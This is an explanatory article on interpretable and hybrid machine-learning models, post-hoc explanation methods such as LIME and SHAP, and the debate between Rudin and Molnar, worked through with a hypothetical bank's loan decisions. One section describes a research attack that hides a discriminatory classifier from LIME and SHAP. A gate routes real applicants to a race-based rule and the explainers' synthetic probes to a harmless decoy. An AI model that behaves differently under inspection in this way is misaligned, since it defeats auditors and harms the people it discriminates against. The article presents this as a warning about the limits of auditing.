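# Interpretable models in front of black-box predictors

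## What does it mean to put an interpretable model in front of a black box?

A predictive model in machine learning is a program that takes a description of a case and returns a label or a number. Banks use such models to predict whether a borrower will repay, and courts in the United States use them to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some of these models are so large that nobody can trace how an input led to an output. An organisation that worries about this can switch to a model small enough to read, keep the large model and try to explain its behaviour afterwards, or split the work, with a readable model handling each case before the large one so that people can follow at least part of the decision.

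### The basic terms

A hypothetical bank has 1,000 loan applications. For each applicant, it records income, debts, missed payments, years in the current job and about sixty other items. Its analysts train an ensemble that adds up the outputs of several hundred decision trees, and the bank approves or refuses each loan based on the total.

The ensemble is a *black box*, a predictor whose steps from input to output people cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) counts a model as a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. If the bank bought its scores from a vendor who refused to disclose the formula, that formula would be a black box to the bank even if it were simple. Neural networks are usually black boxes because they are so complicated. A single prediction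 from one can involve millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025).

An *inherently interpretable model* has a form so simple that its own structure explains its predictions. The bank could drop the ensemble and use a rule list, which a loan officer reads from the top until a line applies:

```
if missed payments in the past year >= 3               -> refuse
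else if debts < 20% of income and job held >= 5 years  -> approve
else                                                   -> refuse
```

How small such a model has to be is a matter of judgement. Rudin holds that there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability, though for data in tables she often finds sparsity a useful measure, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Molnar is stricter and would call only very short trees and very sparse regressions "entirely interpretable", "if at all". He also allows for weaker standards, under which people can understand a model's parts or its individual predictions. An officer can read the coefficients of a regression on all sixty-odd items in the bank's files one at a time, though nobody could keep them all in mind. A large decision tree is too big to understand as a whole, but anyone can follow one applicant's path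 through it, which is probably what matters to an applicant who was refused.

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. The bank keeps its ensemble and asks what change would have reversed the result for one refused applicant, such as 2,000 less in debt. It could also ask for a general summary. In Rudin's example, which also comes from lending, the summary is that the black box predicts a higher chance of default on a new loan for people who are behind on their current credit. The ensemble's decisions stay the same whichever explanation the bank asks for.

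Analysts often produce such explanations with a *surrogate model*, an interpretable model trained to imitate the black box. In the procedure described in the Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, analysts train the black box, run it over a dataset to collect its predictions, and then fit an interpretable model to those predictions. The bank's analysts would fit a small tree to the ensemble's approvals and refusals, without using data on whether anyone repaid a loan. The Alan Turing Institute's *Surrogate Models* calls this kind of surrogate global because it approximates the entire black box, whereas a local surrogate approximates the black box's behaviour around one case.

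*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation or surrogate matches what the black box does. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest measure is the share of cases on which the two agree. If the bank's small tree agrees with the ensemble on 900 of the 1,000 applications, its fidelity is 90%. Rudin objects that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that a person given one cannot tell whether it is right. The average can also hide poor fidelity for a particular group. If 800 applicants are salaried and 200 self-employed, the tree might match the ensemble on 780 of the salaried applicants (97.5%) but only 120 of the self-employed (60%).

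### Three ways to place the readable model

In the formulas below, x is an application, r the readable component, b the black box and f the system as a whole.

**Deciding some cases and passing on the rest.**

f(x) = r(x) if x is in Ω, and b(x) otherwise

Ω (omega) is the set of cases that the readable model keeps. The formula follows Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, and a system of this form is a *hybrid model*. The part that checks whether a case belongs to Ω is the *gate*. The bank can build one by changing a single line of its rule list:

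```
if missed payments in the past year >= 3               -> refuse     (250 applications)
else if debts < 20% of income and job held >= 5 years  -> approve    (350 applications)
else                                                   -> black box  (400 applications)
```

Rules need no separate gate. As Ferry and colleagues point out, the same rules determine which applications they cover and what labels those applications get. An officer can tell which component decided any application by checking whether it meets one of the conditions. For the 600 that a rule settled, the officer also has the full reason, but for the other 400, the officer can see only that neither condition applied.

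The readable part can also be a chain of decision trees instead of a list. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer et al., 2026) places several trees before the black box, and each leaf either labels a case or defers it. One example has two trees with 13 leaves in total. Two leaves of the first tree defer to the second, and three leaves of the second defer to the black box. The formula is unchanged, but Ω now covers every case that reaches a labelled leaf in either tree.

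**Guiding or correcting the black box.**

f(x) = r(x) + b(x)

The readable model gives a starting score and the black box adds an adjustment. Say the bank uses a points card with a pass mark of 50. An applicant earns 62 points, the black box subtracts 15, and the bank refuses the application because the total is only 47. The officer can account for each of the 62 points and can see that the 15-point adjustment reversed the outcome, but can't see how the black box arrived at it.

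In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of combined models, Quesada, del Jesus and González (2024) describe several designs close to this one. Adaptive explanatory neural networks use additive models to capture main effects (what each input contributes by itself), followed by a neural network. Another design pairs ARIMA, a traditional statistical method for forecasting time series, with a neural network so that the combination can capture both linear and nonlinear trends.

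Rules can instead correct the black box when it is unsure. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) keeps the black box's answer if its confidence is above 0.6, a threshold chosen through preliminary trials, and otherwise uses the rules' answer. This resembles a hybrid model, except that the black box runs first and its confidence score determines whether the rules are used. An applicant refused by a rule could read that rule, but the reason the rule decided the case instead of the black box would remain opaque.

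**Selecting the input.**

f(x) = b(the part of x that s picks out)

Here s is a *selector*, which chooses the inputs the black box receives. It might pass on income, debts and missed payments and hold back everything else, including the applicant's postcode. The officer can then say that the ensemble never received the postcode, but it is still unclear how the ensemble combined the three items it did receive. If the selector is itself a neural network, people can see which inputs it chose but not why.

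Rudin makes a related point about saliency maps, which are post-hoc highlights of the image regions a classifier relied on. Knowing which region a network relies on does not tell a user how the network uses it. In her example, two maps of the same dog photograph, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", look essentially the same. A selector offers a firmer guarantee than a saliency map, because the inputs it withholds never reach the predictor. But it also does not show how the predictor uses the inputs that do get through.

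Quesada and colleagues use "hybrid" more broadly than the sense given above, applying it to almost any mixture of readable and opaque components. One of their examples is Greybox XAI, in which a neural network detects the parts of an object in an image and a transparent model works from the list of parts. Because the transparent model comes last, its reasoning is clear, but its inputs come from a process that nobody can follow.

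### Why a rule that decides has perfect fidelity

A surrogate belongs to none of these arrangements. With a surrogate, f(x) = b(x) for every application, so if the bank deleted the surrogate, no applicant's result would change. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) makes the same distinction: an explainer only describes decisions, whereas the interpretable half of a hybrid model helps make them.

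The difference between the surrogate tree and the rule list is easiest to see when their wording is identical. Suppose both begin with "three or more missed payments: refuse", and an applicant has missed four.

In the hybrid model, the program checks the number of missed payments, finds four and returns a refusal without running the ensemble. "Refused because of three or more missed payments" is a complete record of the computation, so the explanation must match the decision. This is true of all 600 applications that the rules settle, and would be true of any future application they settle.

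With the surrogate, the ensemble still computes its answer from all sixty-odd items, and the line about missed payments is an estimate of that answer. The estimate can fail in two ways. The ensemble may have approved the loan, perhaps because a high income outweighed the missed payments, in which case the tree gives a reason for a refusal that never happened. Or the ensemble may have refused the loan on other grounds. Rudin warns that an explanation model can reproduce a black box's outputs almost perfectly while using completely different features. For example, people who miss payments tend to carry heavy debts, and the ensemble may have based its refusal on the debts alone. Rudin adds that a surrogate that always matched the black box would make it redundant, since the bank could use the surrogate instead.

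*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) therefore claims 100% fidelity for the cases the rules decide. I think the claim is right but narrower than it may sound.

The claim holds, but the rule is faithful only to the hybrid model's decision. It does not show how the ensemble would have treated the same applicant. A decision can also be explained faithfully and still be wrong, since the applicant with four missed payments might have repaid every instalment. The order of the rules is part of the explanation too, because an approval under the second rule depends on the first rule not applying as well as on low debts and a steady job.

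For the 400 applications that reach the ensemble, the bank still has no interpretable model of the decision. Wang and Lin suggest that a hybrid model can serve as a preliminary step, with a post-hoc explainer then applied to the black box's decisions. The bank could fit a surrogate to those 400 applications alone, but all the doubts about the surrogate's fidelity to the ensemble would still apply.

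The terminology is not settled on this point either. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls companion rule lists, a type of hybrid model from 2020, "rule-list surrogates". In the terms used above, they are not surrogates, because they make predictions themselves.

### Transparency as a share of cases

Wang introduced a measure of how much of the work the readable part does. The *transparency* of a hybrid model is the share of cases that its interpretable component decides. For the bank:

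transparency = (250 + 350) / 1,000 = 0.6

A pure black box has a transparency of 0, a pure interpretable model has a transparency of 1, and hybrid models fall in between. Heile and colleagues report the complement, the deferral rate, which is 0.4 at the bank. Ferry and colleagues define transparency as the probability that a new case falls inside Ω, which the bank has to estimate by counting cases. Transparency can change even if the rules stay fixed. In a recession, for example, more applicants would miss payments, so the first line would apply to more of them.

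Transparency measures only coverage. The experiments in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) start their search for a better model from a one-line rule that gives every case the most common label. This rule has a transparency of 1.0 no matter how many cases it gets wrong, so Wang's training objective also counts errors and the number of rules.

The figure is also an average over people. The rules give each applicant either a complete reason or almost no reason. An overall 0.6 could combine 0.7 among the 800 salaried applicants with 0.2 among the 200 self-employed.

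The transparency measure suits hybrid models but does not work well for the other arrangements. When the ensemble adjusts every score, or decides every case from selected inputs, the interpretable part decides no case alone. Transparency is then 0, even though the officer can read the points card or the list of inputs.

### From NBTree to the partial substitute

Researchers combined different kinds of model long before anyone measured transparency. The earliest example in Wang's survey of earlier work is Kohavi's NBTree of 1996, which joined decision trees to naive Bayes classifiers, a simple probabilistic method. In 2000 Shin and colleagues combined a neural network with memory-based learning. In 2006 Hua and Zhang combined a support vector machine, usually considered a black box, with logistic regression to forecast irregular demand for spare parts. Wang and Lin also point to research on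 neural-symbolic systems, which connect neural networks with symbolic rules or expert systems. A fairly small community had pursued this research for two decades.

A system from 2015 came closer to the later idea. It used a tree to divide the cases into regions and gave each region its own sparse additive model.

Wang's partial substitute of 2019 differed from these in needing only the black box's predictions on the training data. It therefore works with any type of model, and the owner can keep the design confidential. Wang reasons that the most accurate model overall need not be the best everywhere, so the method looks for cases where the black box is "overkill" and uses rules for them instead. Wang compares this to a hospital where a nurse or resident handles textbook symptoms and senior doctors see the unusual patients. The rules also need fewer inputs, which saves money when each input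 is an expensive medical test.

Heile and colleagues credit this work with introducing hybrid models for interpretability and connect it to research on classifiers that abstain or defer on cases that are too hard. Wang's version, Hybrid Rule Sets, has one set of rules for positive cases and one for negative cases. In one model trained on heart-disease records, one rule predicts disease for patients under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178, and another predicts no disease for patients over 40 whose chest pain is not of a particular type. The black box makes the prediction for patients whom no rule covers.

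## Why not explain the black box afterwards, and what does Molnar argue?

Instead of building a hybrid model, the bank could use the ensemble for all 1,000 applications and run a post-hoc method whenever somebody wants a reason. This would keep the ensemble's accuracy and save the analysts the work of looking for rules. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that reasons obtained this way are not good enough when the stakes are high. Christoph Molnar, a statistician whose 2022 dissertation, *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, is about such methods, thinks that they often are, though he and Rudin agree on more than this difference suggests.

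### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that a perfect post-hoc explanation would make the black box redundant, while an imperfect one is sometimes wrong without anyone knowing when. She also argues that an officer who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the ensemble.

The strength of this argument depends on what counts as an explanation. Rudin means a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour, and the argument holds against such a model. It is weaker against a statement about a single case, such as the counterfactual "2,000 less in debt would have meant approval". The bank can check this by running the ensemble on the altered application. If the ensemble approves it, the statement is true, even though it could not replace the ensemble. Rudin also objects that an explanation can be correct and still leave out so much that it makes no sense, and this objection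 does apply here. The applicant learns of one change that would have helped, but not why the debt outweighed eleven years in the same job.

Rudin's main example of a misleading explanation concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that judges in the United States use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of the score, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A model that used race could therefore reproduce the scores fairly well without matching how COMPAS computes them. The formula is secret, so Rudin does not claim that COMPAS ignores race, only that ProPublica could not tell from its own model which inputs COMPAS uses. She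 would rather people called such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations.

Other objections concern the people who work with the score. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know it is missing. The score also draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain a mistake. (With independent errors, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.) Even a perfect explanation method would only explain the score computed from the mistyped data. When something goes wrong, analysts also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

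Rudin's argument concerns high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. She accepts black boxes during development, for instance to find out how much accuracy is achievable. Her argument also depends on her claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, since a bank that could switch to a rule list without losing accuracy would have little reason to explain an ensemble.

### How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

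LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) are two of the best-known post-hoc methods. Both take a single prediction and return a number for each input, positive if the input raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it.

LIME starts from one application and makes many copies of it with random changes. It runs the ensemble on every copy and fits a small linear model to the results, so it is a local surrogate. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the quantity that the linear model has to minimise as

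Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, g is the linear model, and x′ is an altered copy. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies that resemble the original application, and Ω(g) is a penalty on the number of inputs the linear model uses.

SHAP uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payout. It estimates what the ensemble would have predicted without an input by replacing that input's value with values from other applicants.

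Suppose the bank's ensemble used only income and debts, and its average score over all applicants was 0.40. With one applicant's income filled in and the debts left open, the average score is 0.60. With only the debts filled in, it is 0.30. With both filled in, it is 0.45, the applicant's actual score. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes after the debts, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.175. Debts lower the score by 0.10 if they come first and by 0.15 if they come after income, so their Shapley value is −0.125. The average score plus the two Shapley values equals the applicant's score: 0.40 + 0.175 − 0.125 = 0.45.

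That exact sum can be falsely reassuring, because it guarantees that the numbers account for the whole score but not that they describe how the ensemble got there. Both methods also depend on the ensemble's scores for made-up cases. In *SHAP*, a chapter of his textbook, Molnar points out that mixing one case's values with another's ignores the connections between inputs, so the method can put weight on unlikely cases and give unreliable results. For example, a made-up applicant might be 19 years old with 25 years in the current job. The ensemble will still return a score, although its training data contained nobody like that.

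### Explanations that hide a biased model

Slack and colleagues used this weakness to make discriminatory classifiers look harmless. Their construction is

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

where f decides purely by a sensitive attribute such as race and ψ (psi) decides by something irrelevant. The formula has the same shape as that of a hybrid model, with a gate that separates real people from the explainer's artificial cases. Real people get the biased decision. The explainer mostly gets answers from ψ, so its explanation mostly describes ψ.

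They tested this on COMPAS records from Florida, crime figures for American communities, and German credit data. The table shows the share of test cases in which a harmless input replaced the sensitive attribute as the most important input.

| Dataset | Cases in dataset | Bias hidden from LIME | Bias hidden from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 100% | 100% |
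| German credit | 1,000 | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the researchers used two harmless inputs as decoys instead of one, their success rate against it fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on the community data. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also followed the biased rule less closely, agreeing with it on only 75% to 91% of test cases, while those built to fool LIME agreed with it on every case.

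These experiments assume a builder who wants to deceive and an inspector who can only query the model from outside. They do not show that LIME and SHAP mislead an honest bank about its own ensemble. The researchers also tested the kernel version of SHAP, which the standard software no longer uses, and others have looked for defences, as in *SHLIME* (2025). But both methods can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Gruber, in *LIME and Sampling*, a seminar chapter that Molnar supervised, warns that LIME's random sampling can produce very different weights when it is rerun on the same case. SHAP ranks the inputs misleadingly for some simple classifiers with no hidden gate.

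The result matters most for regulators. Slack and colleagues conclude that existing post-hoc methods are not sufficient to establish whether a classifier discriminates in sensitive applications. Nobody can hide a gate of this sort in a rule list, because anyone can read every line. A hybrid model gives that protection only for the cases its rules decide. The black box that handles the remaining 400 applications could still contain such a gate. However, Slack and colleagues also cite legal scholars who found that bias is hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, because an innocent-looking input may be correlated with race.

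### Molnar's two routes to interpretability

In March 2025, Molnar announced the third edition of *Interpretable Machine Learning* in his newsletter, *Mindful Modeler*. The new edition sorts methods by what people want from them. In *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter written for it, Molnar admits that researchers, himself included, rarely discuss which goals their new methods serve. He names three goals: improving a model, justifying it and its predictions to other people, and discovering something about the world.

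The two routes to these goals are inherently interpretable models, which Molnar calls interpretability by design, and post-hoc methods. For both, *Methods Overview* recommends asking whether the whole model, its parts or only its predictions become interpretable. One of Molnar's examples is an image classifier that finds the labelled pictures most similar to a new one and returns their most common label. Showing those pictures fully explains a prediction, even if nobody can understand the model as a whole.

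Interpretability by design works well for improving a model. In Molnar's recurring example, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Asthma is a risk factor, but doctors had treated these patients earlier and more aggressively, and the model had no data on treatment. Researchers caught the error only because the model was interpretable. Post-hoc methods can also help improve a model. When Molnar entered a competition to forecast water supply, he ranked the inputs by importance and found that mountain snow mattered most, so he looked for better snow data, which improved his forecasts.

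*Methods Overview* comes close to Rudin's position on justification. Models that are interpretable by design "often faithfully explain how predictions were made", which Molnar considers one of their great strengths. Among post-hoc methods, he thinks counterfactuals and plots that vary one input while holding the others fixed can be very useful for justifying a prediction, because they reflect what the model actually returns. LIME and SHAP are themselves a kind of model on top of the model, and he warns, citing Rudin, that they may not be suitable when the stakes are high. A bank that followed this advice would give a refused applicant a counterfactual and use SHAP only for internal analysis.

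Molnar calls interpretable models "a mixed bag" for discovery. It is easy to see what they do, but a scientist who reads a coefficient as a fact about the world has to assume that the model's structure reflects the world. That assumption is hard to defend if another model predicts better. Often several models also perform about equally well but support different interpretations, which is known as the Rashomon effect.

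Molnar sees overlap between using interpretable models and explaining black boxes afterwards. Boosted trees count as a black box, but limiting each tree to one split produces something close to an additive model, which people can read input by input. Users have to process the coefficients of a logistic regression before they mean much, even though the model counts as interpretable. He advises readers to "mix and match".

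### The case for methods that work with any model

Molnar gives most of his textbook to model-agnostic methods, which need only a model's inputs and outputs. According to *Methods Overview*, they all follow the same steps: sample some data, change it, collect the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregate the results. Their great advantage is flexibility. If the bank replaced its ensemble with a neural network, it could keep the plots and reports its officers had learned to read, whereas switching from a linear regression to a rule list would force them to learn a new way of reading the model.

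In *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, Molnar (2023) challenges the view, for which he cites Rudin, that people should use only interpretable models when the stakes are high. His first objection is that the definition of an interpretable model is ambiguous. One group of people may understand a linear regression while another may not, and analysts can make any regression hard to understand by transforming its target or adding thousands of inputs. His second is that the models that predict best are often not interpretable, so using only interpretable ones might mean fewer sales or more missed cases of sepsis. He proposes model-agnostic interpretation as the answer.

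The ambiguity problem is a weak argument for post-hoc methods, because their explanations can also be hard to interpret. LIME produces a small linear model, which does not help someone who cannot read one, and SHAP values are confusing in other ways. The accuracy problem is the stronger argument, but its force depends on how often a black box is more accurate than an interpretable model.

Molnar makes a stronger argument with the story of Sepsis Watch, a warning system at Duke's hospitals. A neural network scored patients for their risk of sepsis without giving reasons, and nurses passed the alerts on to doctors. Doctors asked what the nurses had noticed that they had not, and the nurses, feeling responsible, made up explanations from the patients' charts. One assumed that the model was reacting to particular words in the medical record, though it had not been trained on text. Another was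 wrong about the influence of laboratory values. When a black box comes without explanations, its users may make up wrong ones. But the story does not show that SHAP would have done better than the nurses, and it is just as good a reason to want a readable model.

### Global surrogates and R-squared

Rudin's dilemma fits global surrogates best, and Molnar's treatment of them concedes a good deal of it. He measures fidelity with R-squared, a statistic that usually shows how well a model fits data but here shows how well the surrogate fits the black box:

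R² = 1 − SSE / SST

SSE is the sum of the squared differences between the surrogate's predictions and the black box's. SST is the sum of the squared differences between the black box's predictions and their average. An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the black box's predictions perfectly, and an R² near 0 means it captures almost none of their variation.

Suppose the bank's ensemble estimates the chance of repayment for four applicants, A, B, C and D, and a small surrogate tree puts A and B in one leaf and C and D in another. The ensemble's average estimate is 0.6.

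| Applicant | Ensemble | Tree | (Tree − ensemble)² | (Ensemble − 0.6)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sum | | | 0.04 | 0.20 |

R² is therefore 1 − 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.8.

Molnar says there is no clear cut-off for when R² is high enough, and raises 50%, 80% and 99% as possibilities. The example shows why an R² of 0.8 is not enough on its own to establish that the tree is an adequate stand-in for the ensemble. If the bank approves every score of 0.75 or more, the ensemble approves only A while the tree approves A and B, so they disagree about one applicant in four. The tree also gives A and B the same score, and R² for that pair alone is 1 − 0.02 / 0.02 = 0. Molnar warns more generally that the fit can be much worse on some subsets of the data than on others.

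Molnar also accepts the other half of Rudin's dilemma. In one example, he trains a decision tree to imitate a black box that predicts daily bicycle rentals. He says that if the fit were perfect, one could throw away the black box and use the tree, and that even a very close fit might be a reason to switch. He disagrees with Rudin about surrogates that fit well but less closely, which he considers informative as long as people know how good the fit is.

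He also warns that a surrogate supports conclusions about the model, not about the data. The calculation above doesn't use any information about who repaid. If A and B had defaulted and C and D had repaid every instalment, R² would still be 0.8. The tree would still describe the ensemble well, but the ensemble would be useless. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) similarly contrasts surrogates, which represent another model, with the simplified models that scientists build, which represent something in the world.

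The distinction applies to other post-hoc methods too. To demonstrate it, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained boosted trees on a small sample with 20 random inputs and an unrelated random target. SHAP showed that the model relied on several of the inputs. A second method, which shuffles an input's values and measures how much the error grows on new data, showed that none of them mattered. Both results were correct, since the model did use those inputs but they did not help it predict new data. An analyst who took the SHAP values for facts about the world would have inferred relationships that did not exist.

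### Needless complexity, and black boxes in science

Molnar and colleagues list the unnecessary use of complex models as one pitfall, which occurs when analysts use a black box even though an interpretable model would have performed as well or only negligibly worse. Post-hoc methods do not make up for this, they argue, because interpretable models "still offer a higher degree of transparency", a point for which the paper cites Rudin. The paper's examples include studies of fetal growth and heart disease in which logistic regression matched more complex methods.

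They recommend starting with a linear regression or a decision tree and adding complexity in steps. A generalized additive model is a useful middle stage. It gives each input its own smooth curve and adds the curves together, with interactions only where the analyst specifies them. One training method, component-wise boosting, can move gradually from a sparse linear model to such curves, so the analyst sees how much each increase in complexity improves performance. A complex model is justified only if the gain is both significant and relevant, which the analyst has to judge. *Inherently Interpretable Models*, a set of course slides from LMU Munich, where Molnar took his doctorate, gives a borderline example. On the bicycle data, a linear model reached an R² of 0.83 against the real rental numbers, and tuned boosting reached 0.89.

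Comparing models by complexity requires a way to measure it, and Molnar and colleagues mention two. One breaks the prediction function into components, such as the effect of income alone, the effect of debts alone and the extra effect of the two together, and measures how complex the components are. The other checks how stable the predictions are. With a number for complexity, software could search for models that are both accurate and simple. But they consider the problem open, because interpretability has several definitions depending on the context. Rudin instead concludes from the lack of a single definition that each field should work out what a readable model means for its own problems.

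Molnar is most willing to defend black-box models in science. In *Goals of Interpretability*, he describes researchers who used random forests, a black-box method that combines many decision trees, to predict almond yields from fertilizer use and other inputs. They applied interpretation methods to learn how fertilizer affected the predicted yield. In Molnar's view, prediction alone would not have been enough. The book's *Introduction* cites a survey in which scientists' biggest concern about machine learning was more reliance on pattern recognition without understanding.

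Molnar does not claim that post-hoc methods remove the concern. He and the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, who also co-wrote the pitfalls paper, have written a book on how to justify machine learning in science, which in his view "requires more than just thinking about interpretability". According to the pitfalls paper, most interpretation methods describe the model, and they reveal something about the process behind the data only if the model approximates that process well enough. Predictive performance therefore matters here in a way that it does not in Rudin's argument, because a model that predicts poorly may describe almonds badly even if readers can see exactly how it works. But the paper also says that considering interpretable models improves the chance of finding the true relationship, so Molnar's preference for performance does not justify skipping them.

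### Is an imperfect explanation better than none?

Molnar answers critics of post-hoc methods most directly in a newsletter post, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* (XAI means explainable AI). He objects to what he calls explainability perfectionism, the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. He accepts many of the criticisms as guidance for research, but argues that in practice people should use an imperfect method as long as it does more good than harm. He gives the example of toasters, which he still considers a net benefit even though he once got an electric shock from touching a heating element with a spoon.

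As evidence, Molnar reports that in his own work, different methods applied to the same model have usually given a coherent picture of it. He also points out that for a linear regression, an input's SHAP value is what one would hope: its coefficient times its value, minus the average of that product over the data. For additive models, SHAP values follow the model's own curves. He concedes that interactions between inputs make SHAP values harder to interpret.

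The algebra is correct, but it applies to the models that least need explaining. Rudin's objection concerns models full of interactions, where Molnar himself says that SHAP values are tricky to read. Molnar's standard is net benefit, but he thinks measuring it is not feasible, because that would take a representative sample of the real uses of explanation methods and a way to measure success. So the pragmatist and the perfectionist are both guessing whether the methods do more good than harm. The guess that they help looks reasonable for an analyst who uses SHAP to find a data error, since checking the data will expose a bad lead, but much less reasonable for a refused applicant, who has no way to check anything.

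In an April 2025 post, Molnar warned that SHAP interpretations depend on the background data, the cases SHAP uses for comparison. A good income may raise an applicant's score considerably compared with all applicants but contribute nothing compared with other high earners. Both explanations are valid, each for its own comparison. A bank that chose the comparison group without telling the applicant could therefore make income look important or irrelevant without changing the ensemble.

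### Where Rudin and Molnar part

Rudin and Molnar disagree more about how to respond to the limits of post-hoc methods than about the limits themselves. Both think that analysts turn to black boxes too readily, and neither would rely on LIME or SHAP to justify a high-stakes decision. Rudin concludes that the analyst should build an interpretable model instead. She writes that in her work in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she has yet to find a high-stakes application that required a complete black box. Molnar expects the best predictor to be a black box in many applications. He is currently writing a book about tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained models for tables and another kind of black box that increasingly predicts best. In his view, a partial explanation is worth having if the black box is going to be used anyway.

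They also have different readers in mind. Rudin writes about bail, parole and medicine, where someone can lose their liberty or health because of a wrong explanation. Molnar writes for practitioners in general, including marketing teams who want to know why customers leave. There, a misleading SHAP value may lead the company to waste a few vouchers. Much of their apparent disagreement disappears when both consider the same decision, but not in a case like sepsis, where the stakes are high and Molnar worries about the patients a weaker model would miss.

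A hybrid model is one possible response to such a case, but Molnar does not discuss putting an interpretable model in front of a black box in his overview of methods and goals, the pitfalls paper, or his defence of imperfect explanations. When he recommends mixing approaches, he means applying post-hoc methods to readable models, for example using a ranking of inputs to justify a rule list as a whole. His advice to start simple and add complexity is about choosing one model for all cases.

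This suggests a hybrid, though that is an inference and not Molnar's own proposal. If an analyst should use a complex model only where it brings a relevant gain, the same test can apply case by case, with the black box reserved for applicants on whom it does better. Molnar's remark that a surrogate may be close to the black box in one part of the data and far from it in another also supports this approach. Where the two agree, the bank could let the readable model decide, and its explanation would then describe the actual decision process rather than estimate it. Rudin's doubts about post-hoc explanations still apply in full to cases where the models diverge.

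## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

If a rule list predicted repayment much worse than the ensemble, the bank would pay for readable decisions with bad loans. Many people expect a readable model to do worse and call this the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They use the phrase for three different claims:

- Restricting the bank to a smaller class of models cannot lower the best error it can reach on its training data.
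- Complex models usually predict new cases better than simple models do.
- On one given task, the best interpretable model is worse than the best black box.

The claim about training error is true by definition, but neither of the others follows from it.

### Why training error does not settle the question

Let F₂ be the class of all decision trees and F₁ the class of trees with at most four leaves. Every tree in F₁ is also in F₂, so

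lowest training error in F₂ ≤ lowest training error in F₁

An analyst who may use any tree can still pick the best four-leaf tree. So on any dataset, the lowest training error among all trees is no higher than the lowest among four-leaf trees, and the two may well be equal.

The bank also needs accurate predictions for future applicants. A program that stored all 1,000 past applications with their outcomes would make no training errors, but it could not predict the outcome of a new application. The course notes *Trade-Off* describe a less extreme version of this problem, in which a more flexible model can predict worse because it overfits, meaning that it learns chance patterns in the training data. Suppose the ensemble gets 2% of the training cases and 19% of new ones wrong, while the rule list gets 18% and 19% wrong. The ensemble is then no more accurate on new applicants, despite its much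 lower training error.

The claim that complex models usually predict better is about an average over many tasks, which can hide the tasks where they do no better. An ensemble that ties with a readable model on eight datasets and beats it by five points on two others has an average lead of one point.

The bank needs to know whether a readable model is worse on the bank's data, and that is the hardest thing to establish. If an analyst fits one decision tree and finds it worse, the result applies only to that tree. Rudin points out that the usual methods build trees greedily, one condition at a time, and may end up with 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate. When such a tree performs badly, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the search method or a limitation of small trees in general.

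### Rudin's case that the trade-off is a myth

Rudin says it is a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off. She does not dispute the inequality above. Her own methods for training rule lists even put a price on simplicity, since they minimise

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the method keeps an extra rule only when it removes at least one percentage point of training error. But she denies that accuracy on new cases has to suffer. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables whose columns stand for something, such as debts or missed payments. On such data, she writes, complex models (neural networks, boosted trees and random forests) and much simpler ones (such as logistic regression and decision lists) often show no significant difference in performance after preprocessing.

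Rudin criticizes a chart that DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, published in 2016 when it called for proposals on explainable AI. The chart shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. She objects that it isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. She also asks which algorithms a real version would compare, since comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would be unfair.

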